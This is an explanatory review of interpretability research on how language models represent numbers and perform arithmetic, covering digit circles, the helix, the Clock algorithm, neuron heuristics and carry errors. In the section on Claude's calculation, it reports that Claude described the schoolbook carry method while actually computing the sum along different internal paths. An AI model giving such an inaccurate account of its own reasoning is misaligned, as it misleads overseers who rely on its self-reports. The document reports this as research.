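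Levy and Geva tested whether Llama uses the digit circles by giving it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moving one digit to the opposite side of its circle at layer 3. This changes the digit by 5, so moving the tens digit of 375 should produce the answer 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, and about half of the answers were close to it. An equivalent change along a linear probe's direction gave the intended number less than 1% of the time. The digit circles therefore affect the answer. Levy and Geva suggest that most attempts missed the exact number because the model may have other representations of it, or because some information had moved to later tokens before layer 3.

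They suggest that a model would use such a code because it resists noise. An error of 1% turns 120 into about 121 if the model stores the number as a point on a line, but is too small to change any digit if the model stores each one separately.

The circle for the last digit is the 10-cycle, but the circle for the tens digit differs from the 100-cycle. The tens-digit circle puts every number in the thirties at 108° and then jumps to 144° at 40, while the 100-cycle moves smoothly from 140.4° at 39 to 144° at 40. A probe for the tens digit may not distinguish the two. If it rotates the whole 100-cycle back by 16.2°, every number lands within 16.2° of the correct position for its tens digit, and errors occur only beyond 18°. The probe's success is therefore compatible with either code, provided that the 100-cycle is precise.

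### The helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark combined cycles with a line in one formula. They describe the hidden state of a number a as

h(a) = C · B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

Here 2π is a full turn in radians, and C is a matrix of weights that set how strongly each of the nine terms contributes to each entry of the hidden state. With only the first term and one cycle, the numbers would form an ordinary helix, like a coiled spring. With four cycles, the shape has too many dimensions to picture, but it is still called a helix.

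They chose the periods with a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly a pattern repeats at each possible period. Across GPT-J's hidden states for the numbers 0 to 359, it showed clear peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. The peak at 2 disappeared when they added one more number, so the method is sensitive to the sample. They also included a period of 100, partly because its signal was strong and partly because our number system is decimal. To fit the weights, they reduced each hidden state to its first 100 principal components, used linear regression to find the best match to B(a), and converted the result back to the full hidden state.

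They used activation patching to test whether the model uses the helix, since a good fit alone would not show this. They ran GPT-J on a prompt with the wrong first number, replaced that number's hidden state with the helix approximation for the right number, and measured how much the score of the correct answer rose. For comparison, they also inserted the full hidden state, its first nine principal components, the cycles without the line, and a polynomial with the terms a, a², up to a⁹. The table gives the rise at the best layer for six tasks.

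| Task | Helix | Cycles only | Principal components | Polynomial | Full state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 | 8.34 |
| a − 23 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 | 7.45 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 5.48 |
| a × 1.5 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 | 7.86 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 | 6.70 |

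For addition and subtraction, the helix beat the principal components, even though those preserve as much of the variation between hidden states as nine directions can. Leaving out the line cost little, so addition depends mainly on the cycles. (Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds by rotating them, a method called the Clock algorithm.)

The helix did worse than the principal components on division, multiplication and the equation. The equation is the most puzzling case because its answer is simply a. GPT-J's hidden states must contain information about numbers that some tasks require and the helix leaves out.

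Two checks make it unlikely that the formula succeeded just because it is flexible. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers still beat the principal components in patches for the other 20%, and a helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order had no effect. The helix also did well in Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

### Probes built from waves

A model has only one initial hidden state for each number token, which makes it hard to test a probe on unseen numbers. If 42 is missing from the training examples, an ordinary classifier has no weights for recognising it. The sinusoidal probe in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* avoids this problem by giving every number from 0 to 999 a fixed pattern of sine and cosine values. The probe learns how these patterns relate to hidden states, then picks the number whose pattern best matches a new hidden state. It can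 recognise 42 without having been trained on it, because the pattern for 42 is computed from the same waves as all the others.

This design decoded numbers more accurately than probes for the value, its logarithm or its binary digits. Its accuracy fell to zero when the researchers shuffled the hidden states among the numbers. OLMo 2 32B was the clear exception among the models, as its initial hidden states showed little of the wave pattern. It still got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong, so accurate arithmetic doesn't require periodic initial states. The model may build cycles in later layers or calculate in some other way.

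A small experiment suggests that the pattern affects arithmetic in models that do have it. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the probe misread four numbers: 0, 4, 977 and 999. After the researchers adjusted the initial hidden states of these tokens to fit the pattern, the model's error rate on additions involving them fell from 17.6% to 13.0%.

In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) extended this work to other layers and to ordinary text. They first compared eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. Every model had the same 63 strongest frequencies in its initial hidden states for numbers, while random word tokens showed no such agreement. The figure of 63 makes the result look somewhat stronger than it is, because they chose it as the highest cutoff at which all models agreed perfectly. A second measure,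 based on which tokens have similar hidden states, also showed more agreement between models for numbers than for random tokens, although the Phi models matched the others less well.

Štefánik and colleagues then trained a new version of the probe on numbers in recipes, medical codes, dates and mathematical questions. This version learns the frequency, strength and starting point of each wave. In most layers of six models, it identified more than 80% of unseen numbers exactly, and often more than 90%. In Llama 3.2 1B, a probe trained on one layer also worked on most others, apart from the first and last. They found that this consistency came mainly from information carried over from earlier layers, rather than from each layer working out the number again.

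Long numbers are a harder test because the hidden state of the last token has to contain information from earlier tokens. For numbers of two to six tokens in BBC news articles, the probe recovered the second-to-last token with 99% accuracy in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Accuracy dropped quickly for numbers of more than three tokens, and the fifth token back was almost unrecoverable. A general-purpose method that translates hidden states into likely tokens recovered the second-to-last token only about half the time, so using that method alone would have led to the wrong conclusion that the model had lost much of the number.

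A probe's training examples matter as much as its design. Probes trained on artificial sums in Llama 3.2 1B were accurate on other sums but failed on ordinary text, while those trained on ordinary text worked on both. A likely reason is that artificial prompts are nearly identical except for their numbers, so the probe can rely on any part of the hidden state that tracks the number in them, even if that part holds unrelated information in a recipe or a news article. A probe trained on varied text has to use a pattern that holds across topics. High accuracy on sums is therefore weak evidence that a probe could monitor numbers in real documents.

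### How training produces cycles

*Convergent Evolution* shows that part of the agreement between models has a simpler cause than all of them discovering the same useful code. Peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 appear in every system tested, including old word-embedding models that have no layers. They even appear in a count of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because round numbers are more common than their neighbours.

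A peak shows only that the average hidden state differs according to, say, the last digit. It doesn't show that a probe can read the last digit of an individual number. The paper proves this with a hidden state that has a single entry:

e(n) = A · (last digit of n) + B · (n without its last digit)

A number's value here is A times its last digit plus B times the number formed by its other digits. With A = 5 and B = 60, 37 has the value 5 × 7 + 60 × 3 = 215. Numbers ending in 7 have the values 35, 95, 155, 215 and so on, with numbers ending in all the other digits in between. A linear classifier can divide this line into only ten stretches, one for each digit, so it can be right for at most 10.9% of the numbers from 0 to 999. With B = 0.03, the numbers in this range ending in 7 all have values between 35 and 38, those ending in 8 have values between 40 and 43, and a linear classifier can separate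 the digits perfectly. The strength at period 10 is the same in both cases because it depends only on A.

The researchers trained models with about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of web text, altering the text in different ways to find out what makes last digits readable. They measured how well a linear classifier could read the last digit from the initial hidden state, on a scale from 0% (guessing) to 100% (perfect).

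| Training text | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 85.4% |
| At most eight numbers visible at a time | 77.2% |
| Cut into pieces of 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| Only one number visible at a time | 45.0% |
| Cut into pieces of 2 tokens | 40.6% |
| Numbers swapped with those of other documents | 28.8% |
| Each number replaced at random, with overall frequencies kept | About 0% |

The peaks barely changed in any of these conditions. So how often each number occurs is enough to produce peaks, but a readable last digit requires information about which words and other numbers occur near each number.

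The type of model matters too. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, had stronger peaks than the transformer (the architecture of most current language models) but scored close to zero. Letting information skip past its layers, as it does in a transformer, raised its score to 39%. The optimizer, the procedure that adjusts parameters during training, mattered less. The transformer scored 85.4% with an optimizer called Muon and 72.1% with the more common AdamW, but Mamba-2, a newer recurrent design, did slightly better with AdamW.

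When models train only on addition, tokenization determines whether they reliably develop cycles. Suppose a model with three-digit tokens adds two long numbers whose last groups are 734 and 512. These groups sum to 1,246, so the model has to write 246 and carry 1. Every group wraps around at 1,000 like a cycle, and models trained on such sums developed almost perfect cycles with either optimizer. When the operands and the sum each fit into one token, nothing wraps around. In that case, the result varied with the optimizer and the random starting point, and last digits stayed almost unreadable.

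Which cycles a model learns depends on the base its numbers are written in. A model trained on sums in base 15 learned cycles of 3, 5 and 15, while one trained in base 16 learned none. The researchers say this is because a cycle of 10 splits into independent cycles of 2 and 5, and one of 15 into cycles of 3 and 5, whereas a cycle of 16 has no such split. Their explanation fits the results, but they tested only three bases.

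Among released models, last digits are easy to read at every size tested, from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion). A linear classifier could reliably read the remainder after division by 7 in only one of eight models, DeepSeek-V3, where it scored 84.4%. That remainder has no special role in decimal notation, so DeepSeek-V3's representation includes more than decimal digits.

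In *Manifold Pretraining Engineering*, Hong, Ma and Zhao (2026) added cycles during training to test whether they help. They rewarded models for arranging the hidden states of numbers like points on a helix. In a small model (53 million parameters) that saw little arithmetic, this raised the average accuracy on unseen sums over the training run from 18% to 70%. Accuracy did not improve when the numbers were put in the wrong places on the helix.

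They also tested the components separately while fine-tuning OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. A target with the peaks but no readable remainders lowered accuracy by 2 to 8 percentage points. Readable remainders alone raised it by 4 to 7 points, and the full helix raised it by 10 to 30. These results support the distinction in *Convergent Evolution* more strongly than the original correlations could.

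When Hong and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on a mixture of operations, the helix made multiplication 9 to 12 points less accurate. Adding 3 turns the 10-cycle by 108° whatever the first number is, but multiplying by 3 turns it by an angle that depends on the last digit, so a fixed rotation isn't enough.

The helix helps with addition partly because it encodes place value. A model that receives 47 as a single token has to learn that it consists of 4 tens and 7 units, and the helix supplies this information. Splitting numbers into digit tokens instead sped up learning about as much, and adding the helix to digit tokens helped little. A target with one circle for each digit also worked almost as well as the helix.

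### Line and cycles in the same hidden state

A hidden state can easily combine the line and the cycles. For example, it could have three entries: the number divided by 10, and the cosine and sine of its position on a 10-cycle. The distance between 37 and 47 would then be 1, since they share a last digit and differ only on the line. The distance between 37 and 42 would be 2.06, because they are on opposite sides of the cycle. The cycle matters more than the line for nearby numbers, but the line matters more for distant ones, such as 37 and 87, which would be 5 apart. A linear probe could read the number's size from the first entry, and a circular probe could read its last digit from the other two.

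Which part researchers find depends on how they look:

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss or confuse |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe for size | A direction that rises with the number | The last digits of large numbers |
| Principal components | The largest differences between hidden states | Small differences that the model relies on |
| Distances between selected numbers | The overall spacing | Cycles on which the selected numbers coincide |
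| Fourier transform | Patterns that repeat | Whether individual numbers are readable, and a line, which looks like slow cycles |
| Circular digit probe | Individual digits | Whether a digit has its own circle or comes from a longer cycle |
| Sinusoidal probe | The exact number | Whether size is on a line or on slow waves |

In Cacioli's study of distances, for example, 17 of the 26 numbers are 10 or larger, and all of those end in 0 except the number 15. Numbers ending in 0 share one position on the 10-cycle, so the distances between them can't reveal it. Cacioli planned to look for leftover periodic patterns only if smooth curves explained less than 20% of the variation in distances, but they always explained at least 68%, so the search never took place. The result is good evidence for compressed spacing over long ranges, but it provides little evidence about cycles.

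Cycles alone also cannot explain the compressed spacing of larger numbers. On any cycle, 1 and 10 are as far apart as 101 and 110, because the distance depends only on the difference between the numbers. On a logarithmic line, 1 and 10 are much farther apart than 101 and 110. If a model's hidden states are spaced this way too, they must contain something besides cycles, such as a line or a signal for the number of digits.

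A slow cycle can still resemble a line over a limited range. From 0 to 99, the sine with a period of 100 falls over much of the range, and its correlation with the number is −0.78. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that most parts of the helix occupied nearly independent directions, but the linear part overlapped with this sine. A linear probe for size could therefore use both, and its success would not show how much each contributed.

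GPT-J nevertheless shows signs of both a line and cycles in the same hidden states. The nearly straight first principal component suggests a line, as does the distance between two numbers, which keeps growing as they move apart. Short cycles alone would not produce that growth. The same states also repeat with a period of 10. In the patching test, the line improved the score for addition only from 6.83 to 7.21, so GPT-J seems to add mainly with the cycles. When Hindupur and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 7B Instruct for the larger of two numbers, a single straight direction was enough to control the answer. This difference makes sense, since addition needs the exact last digit and a comparison usually doesn't. But the two results come from different models, and it is still unclear whether one model uses the line and the cycles in the same hidden state for different tasks.

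## How models add and multiply

The patching experiments on GPT-J showed which information about a number the model needs for addition, but not how it computes the sum. To find out, researchers look for the parts of a model that do the calculation and try to work out what each contributes.

### Finding the circuit

A circuit is a minimal set of connected attention heads and MLP blocks that performs one task. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for arithmetic circuits in Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. They used short prompts such as "226 − 68 =", covering the four basic operations, and kept only the prompts that the model answered correctly.

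Researchers first used activation patching to find which parts of Llama 3 8B mattered for arithmetic. While the model processed 226 − 68, they replaced the output of a single attention head or MLP block with its output for an unrelated prompt, such as 21 + 17. They counted the part as important if the correct answer, 158, became less likely or the other prompt's answer, 38, became more likely. Only a few heads had much effect, and each copied information from a number or the operator to the final "=". Most MLP blocks mattered. The first acted on the numbers and the operator, and those in the second half of the model acted on "=". A probe could recover the answer accurately only at "=", and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards, which suggests that the later MLP blocks produce it.

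A list of parts that matter one by one may still be incomplete. Nikankin and colleagues therefore let only the circuit run normally and replaced the output of every other part with its average over all arithmetic prompts. These averages contain nothing specific to 226 − 68. The comparison gives the circuit's faithfulness:

faithfulness = (S(circuit) − S(averages only)) / (S(whole model) − S(averages only))

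S is the score of the correct answer divided by the highest score of any token. A faithfulness of 0 means that the circuit does no better than averages alone, and 1 means that it does as well as the whole model. The circuits in Llama 3 8B averaged 0.96, so by this measure they contain nearly everything that matters. However, a correct answer can score close to the maximum and still rank below another token.

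Researchers can also test how well the circuit for one task supports another, a measure called cross-task faithfulness. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) relies on this measure because two circuits can share many parts and still do different things. But none of these measures shows how a circuit calculates.

### Adding by rotation

The Clock algorithm, which Kantamneni and Tegmark propose for GPT-J, adds two numbers by adding their angles on each cycle. For 36 + 59, the four cycles of the helix give:

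| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total, minus full turns | What the total reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | The sum is divisible by 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | The last digit is 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | The last two digits are 95 |

On the 10-cycle, the angles add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°. A full turn doesn't change the position, so the 10-cycle doesn't record the ten that a person would carry. The model doesn't need a separate carrying step, because the positions on the 100-cycle already include the units of both numbers.

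The difficulty is that hidden states contain the cosine and sine of an angle rather than the angle itself, and adding cosines does not add angles. The cosines of 216° and 324° are −0.81 and 0.81, which add up to 0, but the cosine of 540° is −1. The correct result requires multiplication:

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

Both sines are −0.59. The first formula gives −0.81 × 0.81 − (−0.59) × (−0.59), or about −1. The second gives −0.59 × 0.81 + (−0.81) × (−0.59), or 0. The angle with a cosine of −1 and a sine of 0 is 180°, so the last digit is 5.

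Sums of two numbers below 100 can reach 198. The four cycles can't distinguish 95 from 195, but the straight direction of the helix could. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that many neurons in GPT-J raise and lower the scores of possible answers with a period of 200, which would distinguish the two.

The algorithm comes from research on much smaller models that learned modular addition, in which results wrap around as on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 gives 2. Kantamneni and Tegmark credit it to Neel Nanda and colleagues, who proposed it in 2023 to explain how single-layer transformers solve such sums. Training on modular addition can produce grokking, in which a model seems only to memorise its training examples for a long time and then abruptly begins to solve new ones. According to Beckmann and Queloz, the model typically becomes simpler at that point, as though a compact procedure had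 replaced many memorised cases.

Even these small models don't all use the Clock. Some use a method that other researchers named Pizza, which adds the positions of two numbers on a circle. The result points halfway between their angles, at half the sum of the angles, and an MLP block can then convert this into the full sum. Finding that a model places numbers on a circle is therefore not enough to establish how it adds them.

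### Tracing the sum through GPT-J

GPT-J has 448 attention heads. At the final token, 17 of them account for 80% of the effect that all the heads have together. Kantamneni and Tegmark sorted the 20 most important heads by what they do:

- Eleven heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of the two numbers to the "=" token.
- Four heads in layers 15 to 18 carry a mixture of the two numbers and their sum, and may help to build the sum.
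- Five heads, mostly in layers 24 to 26, pass the finished sum on to the scores for the next token.

The MLP blocks matter more. Eleven of the 28 blocks account for 95% of their combined effect. From layer 14 to layer 18, a helix for the sum describes the blocks' output increasingly well, and most of their influence passes through later parts of the model. From layer 19 onwards, the blocks act more directly on the scores of possible answers.

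Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this account by replacing the hidden state at "=" with a helix for the correct sum. The helix has only nine terms, but at some layers it restored the right answer better than 27 principal components of the real hidden state. The model still solved 80% of the prompts when they held all but about 1% of its neurons at their average values. The inputs to this 1% rose and fell with the two numbers and with their sum, mainly with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. When they replaced the real inputs with a fitted formula made of such waves, the model kept roughly 75% of its performance.

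This is strong evidence for the beginning and end of the process, but not for the middle. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the multiplications of sines and cosines that the Clock requires, so they don't know how the blocks in layers 14 to 18 turn two helices into one. The account also fits Llama 3.1 8B less well than GPT-J or Pythia 6.9B, although Llama is by far the most accurate of the three and gets 98% of sums right. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that Llama uses additional methods, perhaps because its MLP blocks have a different design.

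When GPT-J answers an addition problem with a wrong number, the number is 10 too low in 46% of cases and 10 too high in 28%. Kantamneni and Tegmark think these errors arise after the addition, when the model turns the sum into scores for possible answers. The scores repeat with a period of 10, so if the answer is 95, then 85 and 105 also score highly. A general tendency to favour smaller numbers would explain why answers are more often too low than too high. Forgotten carries don't seem to explain the answers that are 10 too low, because the units of the two numbers would then add up to 10 or more especially often in these cases, and they don't.

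### Approximate size and exact remainders

In an earlier study, *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found a different division of the work. They trained GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) further on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260, and it reached 99.7% accuracy on new questions. They then read its predictions at each layer. Between layers 20 and 30 of 48, the predictions were rarely exactly right but often within 10 of the answer.

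They then converted the output of each attention layer and MLP block into scores for all possible answers, and split these scores into waves. Slow waves, with periods longer than about 10, gave higher scores to numbers near the correct answer, 108. Fast waves did the same for numbers with the right remainder, such as even numbers or those ending in 8. In this example, the five strongest waves together peaked at 108.

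Zhou and colleagues tested whether the model needs both kinds of wave by filtering them out of the layers' outputs. The table shows the resulting accuracy.

| Waves removed | From attention layers | From MLP blocks | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The model's errors fit this explanation. Without slow waves in the MLP blocks, the model usually got the last digit right but missed by 10, 50 or 100. Without fast waves in the attention layers, it missed by less than 6. The answer's approximate size therefore depends mainly on the MLP blocks. Attention layers and MLP blocks both contribute to the last digit, and each can partly replace the other.

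Zhou and colleagues conclude that attention layers do most of the modular addition, whereas in GPT-J the MLP blocks seem to compute the entire sum. The models, prompts and training differ, so both findings could be right. The filters also can't fully distinguish a head that calculates a last digit from one that passes digits to an MLP block to combine, because removing fast waves from the head's output could disrupt either function.

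The initial hidden states that a model learns from ordinary text are important for exact addition. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) from scratch on addition alone, it reached only 54% accuracy. It reached 100% when they took the initial hidden states from the ordinary GPT-2 Small and randomly initialized everything else. GPT-2 XL reached 94% from scratch, but its hidden states for numbers had no strong short cycles, and its wrong answers were often off by one.

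Models that the researchers prompted without further training made mistakes like GPT-J's. In Phi-2, 73% of errors were multiples of 10, compared with 87% in PaLM 2 and 100% in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This fits a mechanism that computes the last digit exactly and the overall size less reliably. But it is weak evidence about the three closed models, because adding column by column and getting the tens wrong produces the same kind of error.

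### Many small rules

Nikankin and colleagues reached a different conclusion by looking at single neurons. In Llama 3 8B, 200 neurons in each of the later MLP blocks, about 1.5% of each block's neurons, were enough to closely reproduce the full model's arithmetic behavior. One neuron activates strongly when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when one of the numbers is in a certain range.

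The researchers call these rules heuristics. No single heuristic gives the answer, but several together can. For 226 − 68, suppose one neuron boosts results from 150 to 180 and another boosts results ending in 8. Only 158, 168 and 178 are boosted by both, and a third rule could single out 158. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a "bag of heuristics" because the model adds up the neurons' contributions rather than following an ordered procedure.

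The researchers matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of rule. Then they switched off all the neurons matched to one type of rule at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts where the rule applied, more than on other prompts. The model still answered some of these prompts correctly, partly because other rules also support the right answer. Accuracy fell much further when the researchers switched off neurons from several rules that applied to the same prompt than when they switched off the same number of neurons from rules that did not apply.

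This also suggests why the model gets some prompts wrong. On average, more rules applied to those prompts than to the ones it answered correctly, but the neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support. In Pythia 6.9B, for which intermediate versions from training are public, the rules accumulated gradually. Removing 25 of these neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero in every version tested. Nikankin and colleagues found no sign of the sudden change from memorising to a compact procedure that grokking would involve, but the first version they tested already did arithmetic well, so they would have missed an earlier change.

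The categories are a weak point because the researchers chose them after looking at the neurons' patterns and counted a 60% overlap as a match. Many neurons therefore follow their category's rule only loosely.

### An algorithm or a set of heuristics?

Both studies include GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B, so differences between models can't fully explain the disagreement. It is partly about how to describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds whenever a sum ends in 5 is described as following a heuristic in one account and as responding to the 10-cycle in the other. The formula that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted is also quite flexible, with 27 adjustable values for each neuron, and its waves with a period of 100 can resemble a stronger response to a range of numbers.

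Switching off neurons doesn't show whether a model uses the Clock algorithm or heuristics either. Under the Clock algorithm, a neuron that reads the 10-cycle would be active only for certain last digits, so removing it would harm some sums more than others, just as it would if the neuron implemented a heuristic.

Researchers could get better evidence from the middle of the calculation by replacing the MLP blocks that build the sum with the angle-addition formulas, then testing the model on pairs of numbers not used in the fitting. Neither study ran this test. If accuracy stayed the same for all pairs, the formulas would describe what the blocks do. If accuracy fell sharply for particular groups of pairs, and those groups matched the ranges and digits that single neurons respond to, separate rules would be the better description.

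Models may also combine the Clock with other methods, as Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use periodic representations, but think that many heuristics use them. On current evidence, the Clock describes how GPT-J adds small numbers fairly well, while Llama 3 seems to rely on a wider variety of patterns. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still treats a unified account of language model arithmetic as an open problem.

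### Claude's calculation and Claude's explanation

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, calculates 36 + 59 along parallel paths. One path estimates the sum as about 92, and the other determines that the last digit is 5, because 6 + 9 ends in 5. Together, these give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

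This resembles the division between slow and fast waves in GPT-2 XL. But the path for the last digit works more like a memorised table of single-digit sums than like a rotation, so it also partly resembles heuristics. The model also uses the entry for 6 + 9 when no sum is written out, for example when it predicts the year of a journal citation from the volume number. Replacing that entry with the one for 9 + 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

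Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts, and that some of what researchers see may be an artifact of the tools. The two-path account is partial and covers only one small model from 2024.

When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote but had to develop its own way of doing it, and nothing in training forced its explanation to match its method.

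Claude's answer of 95 was correct, and the method it described also gives 95, with no mistake in any step. The explanation was wrong only about what the model had done. A mismatch of this kind is therefore not a sign of a wrong result, and a flawless explanation is poor evidence of how the model calculated.

Claude gave its answer before its explanation, so the explanation could not have contributed to the answer. If a model writes out the digits and carries before it answers, the answer can depend on them, so the written steps may be part of the real calculation.

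### Carries in longer numbers

Models write a sum from left to right, starting with the digit that depends on all the others. For example, 4,998 + 3,001 = 7,999, but 4,999 + 3,001 = 8,000, so a change of 1 in the last column changes the first digit the model writes.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied this problem in Qwen3 4B, which receives and writes one digit per token. They gave it 10,000 sums of three 10-digit numbers. Their explanation of its errors starts from a quantity that they call the carry potential, which measures how much the columns further right contribute to the current one:

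Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1,000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11. For the hundreds digit, Φ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives the carry, 1. The hundreds add up to 5, and adding the carry makes the digit 6. The full answer is 651.

Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates Φ with some random error before rounding it down. If the estimate crosses a whole number, the carry is wrong by 1 and so is the digit. For random errors with a normal distribution, the chance of a mistake is

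P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point, σ is the typical size of the error, and Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The best fit to the model's mistakes gave a σ of about 0.05. At that level, the model should get the carry wrong 34% of the time when Φ is 1.02, about 2% of the time at 1.10, and almost never at 1.5. The measured error rate did rise sharply near whole numbers and was lowest halfway between them, and the formula accounted for 80% of its variation. In the pair of sums above, Φ for the first digit is 0.999 and 1.000, so the theory predicts that the model can barely tell them apart.

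A further test supports the view that carries are the main difficulty. Wen and colleagues recalculated each digit from the column sum and carry that probes had decoded from the final layer. This gave the right digit 86.7% of the time. Using the true carry instead of the decoded one raised accuracy to 96.0%, while using the true column sum raised it only to 90.5%.

Their steering experiment is less convincing. Pushing hidden states in the final layer from "digit 4, carry 1" towards "digit 5, carry 2" made the model write 5 instead of 4, and states near the boundary needed a smaller push. But the two groups differ in both the carry and the digit the model is about to write, so the push may only have made the token "5" more likely, which would reveal little about how the model calculates carries.

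*AI-rithmetic* (2026) offers a simpler statistical description, which assumes that a model fails with the same probability p at each of certain positions, called close carries, whatever happened at earlier ones. The chance of getting exactly i of them right before the first failure is then p(1 − p)^i. With p = 0.1, for example, a model would get exactly three right before failing in 7.3% of cases. This pattern matched the mistakes of some models but not all, so errors at different positions are not always independent.

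GPT-J's errors of 10 resemble the off-by-one digits in long sums, since an answer that is 10 too low often has a tens digit that is one too low. But the causes seem to differ. In Qwen3 4B the mistakes cluster where the carry is uncertain, while GPT-J's errors had no such link to carrying. GPT-J's small numbers were also single tokens, so it could produce the whole answer in one step.

### Multiplication errors

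Multiplication involves larger carries than addition. When a model adds three numbers, the carry is at most 2, but in 99 × 99 it reaches 17. The tens column contains 9 × 9 twice, which makes 162, and the 8 carried from the 81 in the units column brings the total to 170.

Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested whether the explanation for addition errors also applies to multiplication. They gave five small open models 16,991 multiplications, ranging from single-digit problems to three-digit numbers times four-digit numbers, and had them answer directly. The explanation failed, because for two-digit numbers in Qwen3.5 2B, errors did not cluster where the carry potential was close to a whole number, and the best-fitting curve predicted the error rate worse than a flat line. Accuracy was still lower for products that involved more carries. Wrong answers were off by only 1.1%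 on average, so the model usually got the approximate size right.

Qwen3.5 2B got the tens digit of the product wrong 3,542 times, and in 92.7% of those cases the wrong digit had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct one. Wrong digits chosen at random would match only 44.4% of the time, because four of the nine possible wrong digits share the correct digit's parity. The match rate in the units digit was 89.8%, but a match was likely there anyway, because three quarters of the products were even and the model tended to produce even digits. In the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands digits, most errors (64% and 85%) were off by one, as in long additions.

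| Model | Wrong tens digits with the right parity | Correct products |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |

The effect appears only in Qwen models. Tokenization alone does not explain this, since Gemma also splits numbers into single digits and Llama showed no effect even when spaces forced it to do the same. Llama and Gemma also got far more products wrong, so they may have been guessing too often for the effect to appear. But accuracy doesn't determine the strength of the effect, because the smaller Qwen3.5 model solved more problems than the larger one but showed a much weaker effect.

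Bolton and colleagues suggest that the models track parity more reliably than exact digits, which would fit the periodic representations found in other studies. A 2-cycle for the whole product can't be the explanation, because the correct answer to 36 × 59, 2,124, and the wrong answers 2,134 and 2,144 are all even. They differ in their remainder after division by 4, which is 0 for 2,124 and 2,144 but 2 for 2,134. The model would need a cycle of 4 or 20 for the whole number, or a separate 2-cycle for the tens digit. The study examined only written answers, so it can't show which of these the model has, if any.

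## Counts that are never written down

When a model adds 57 and 24, both numbers are in the text, and the model can look up a hidden state for each. Other quantities, such as the number of characters in a line or items in a list, may appear nowhere in the text, so a model that uses one has to build the count from tokens that aren't numbers.

The most detailed study of such a count, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks. Anthropic's researchers did this work on the company's own small commercial model, and Anthropic also studied how that model does addition.

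### "Aluminum" and "tin"

Many emails, source code files and court rulings have lines of limited width. To predict the next token in such a text, a model has to predict where each line ends, even though it receives tokens rather than characters.

The main example is a pair of prompts with a maximum line width of 50 characters. In one, the last line so far reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. The next word should be "aluminum", but with the space before it, that word would bring the line to 51 characters, so the correct next token is a newline. In the other prompt, the atomic number is 50 and the next word is "tin", which the model should write because it would bring the line to only 46 characters.

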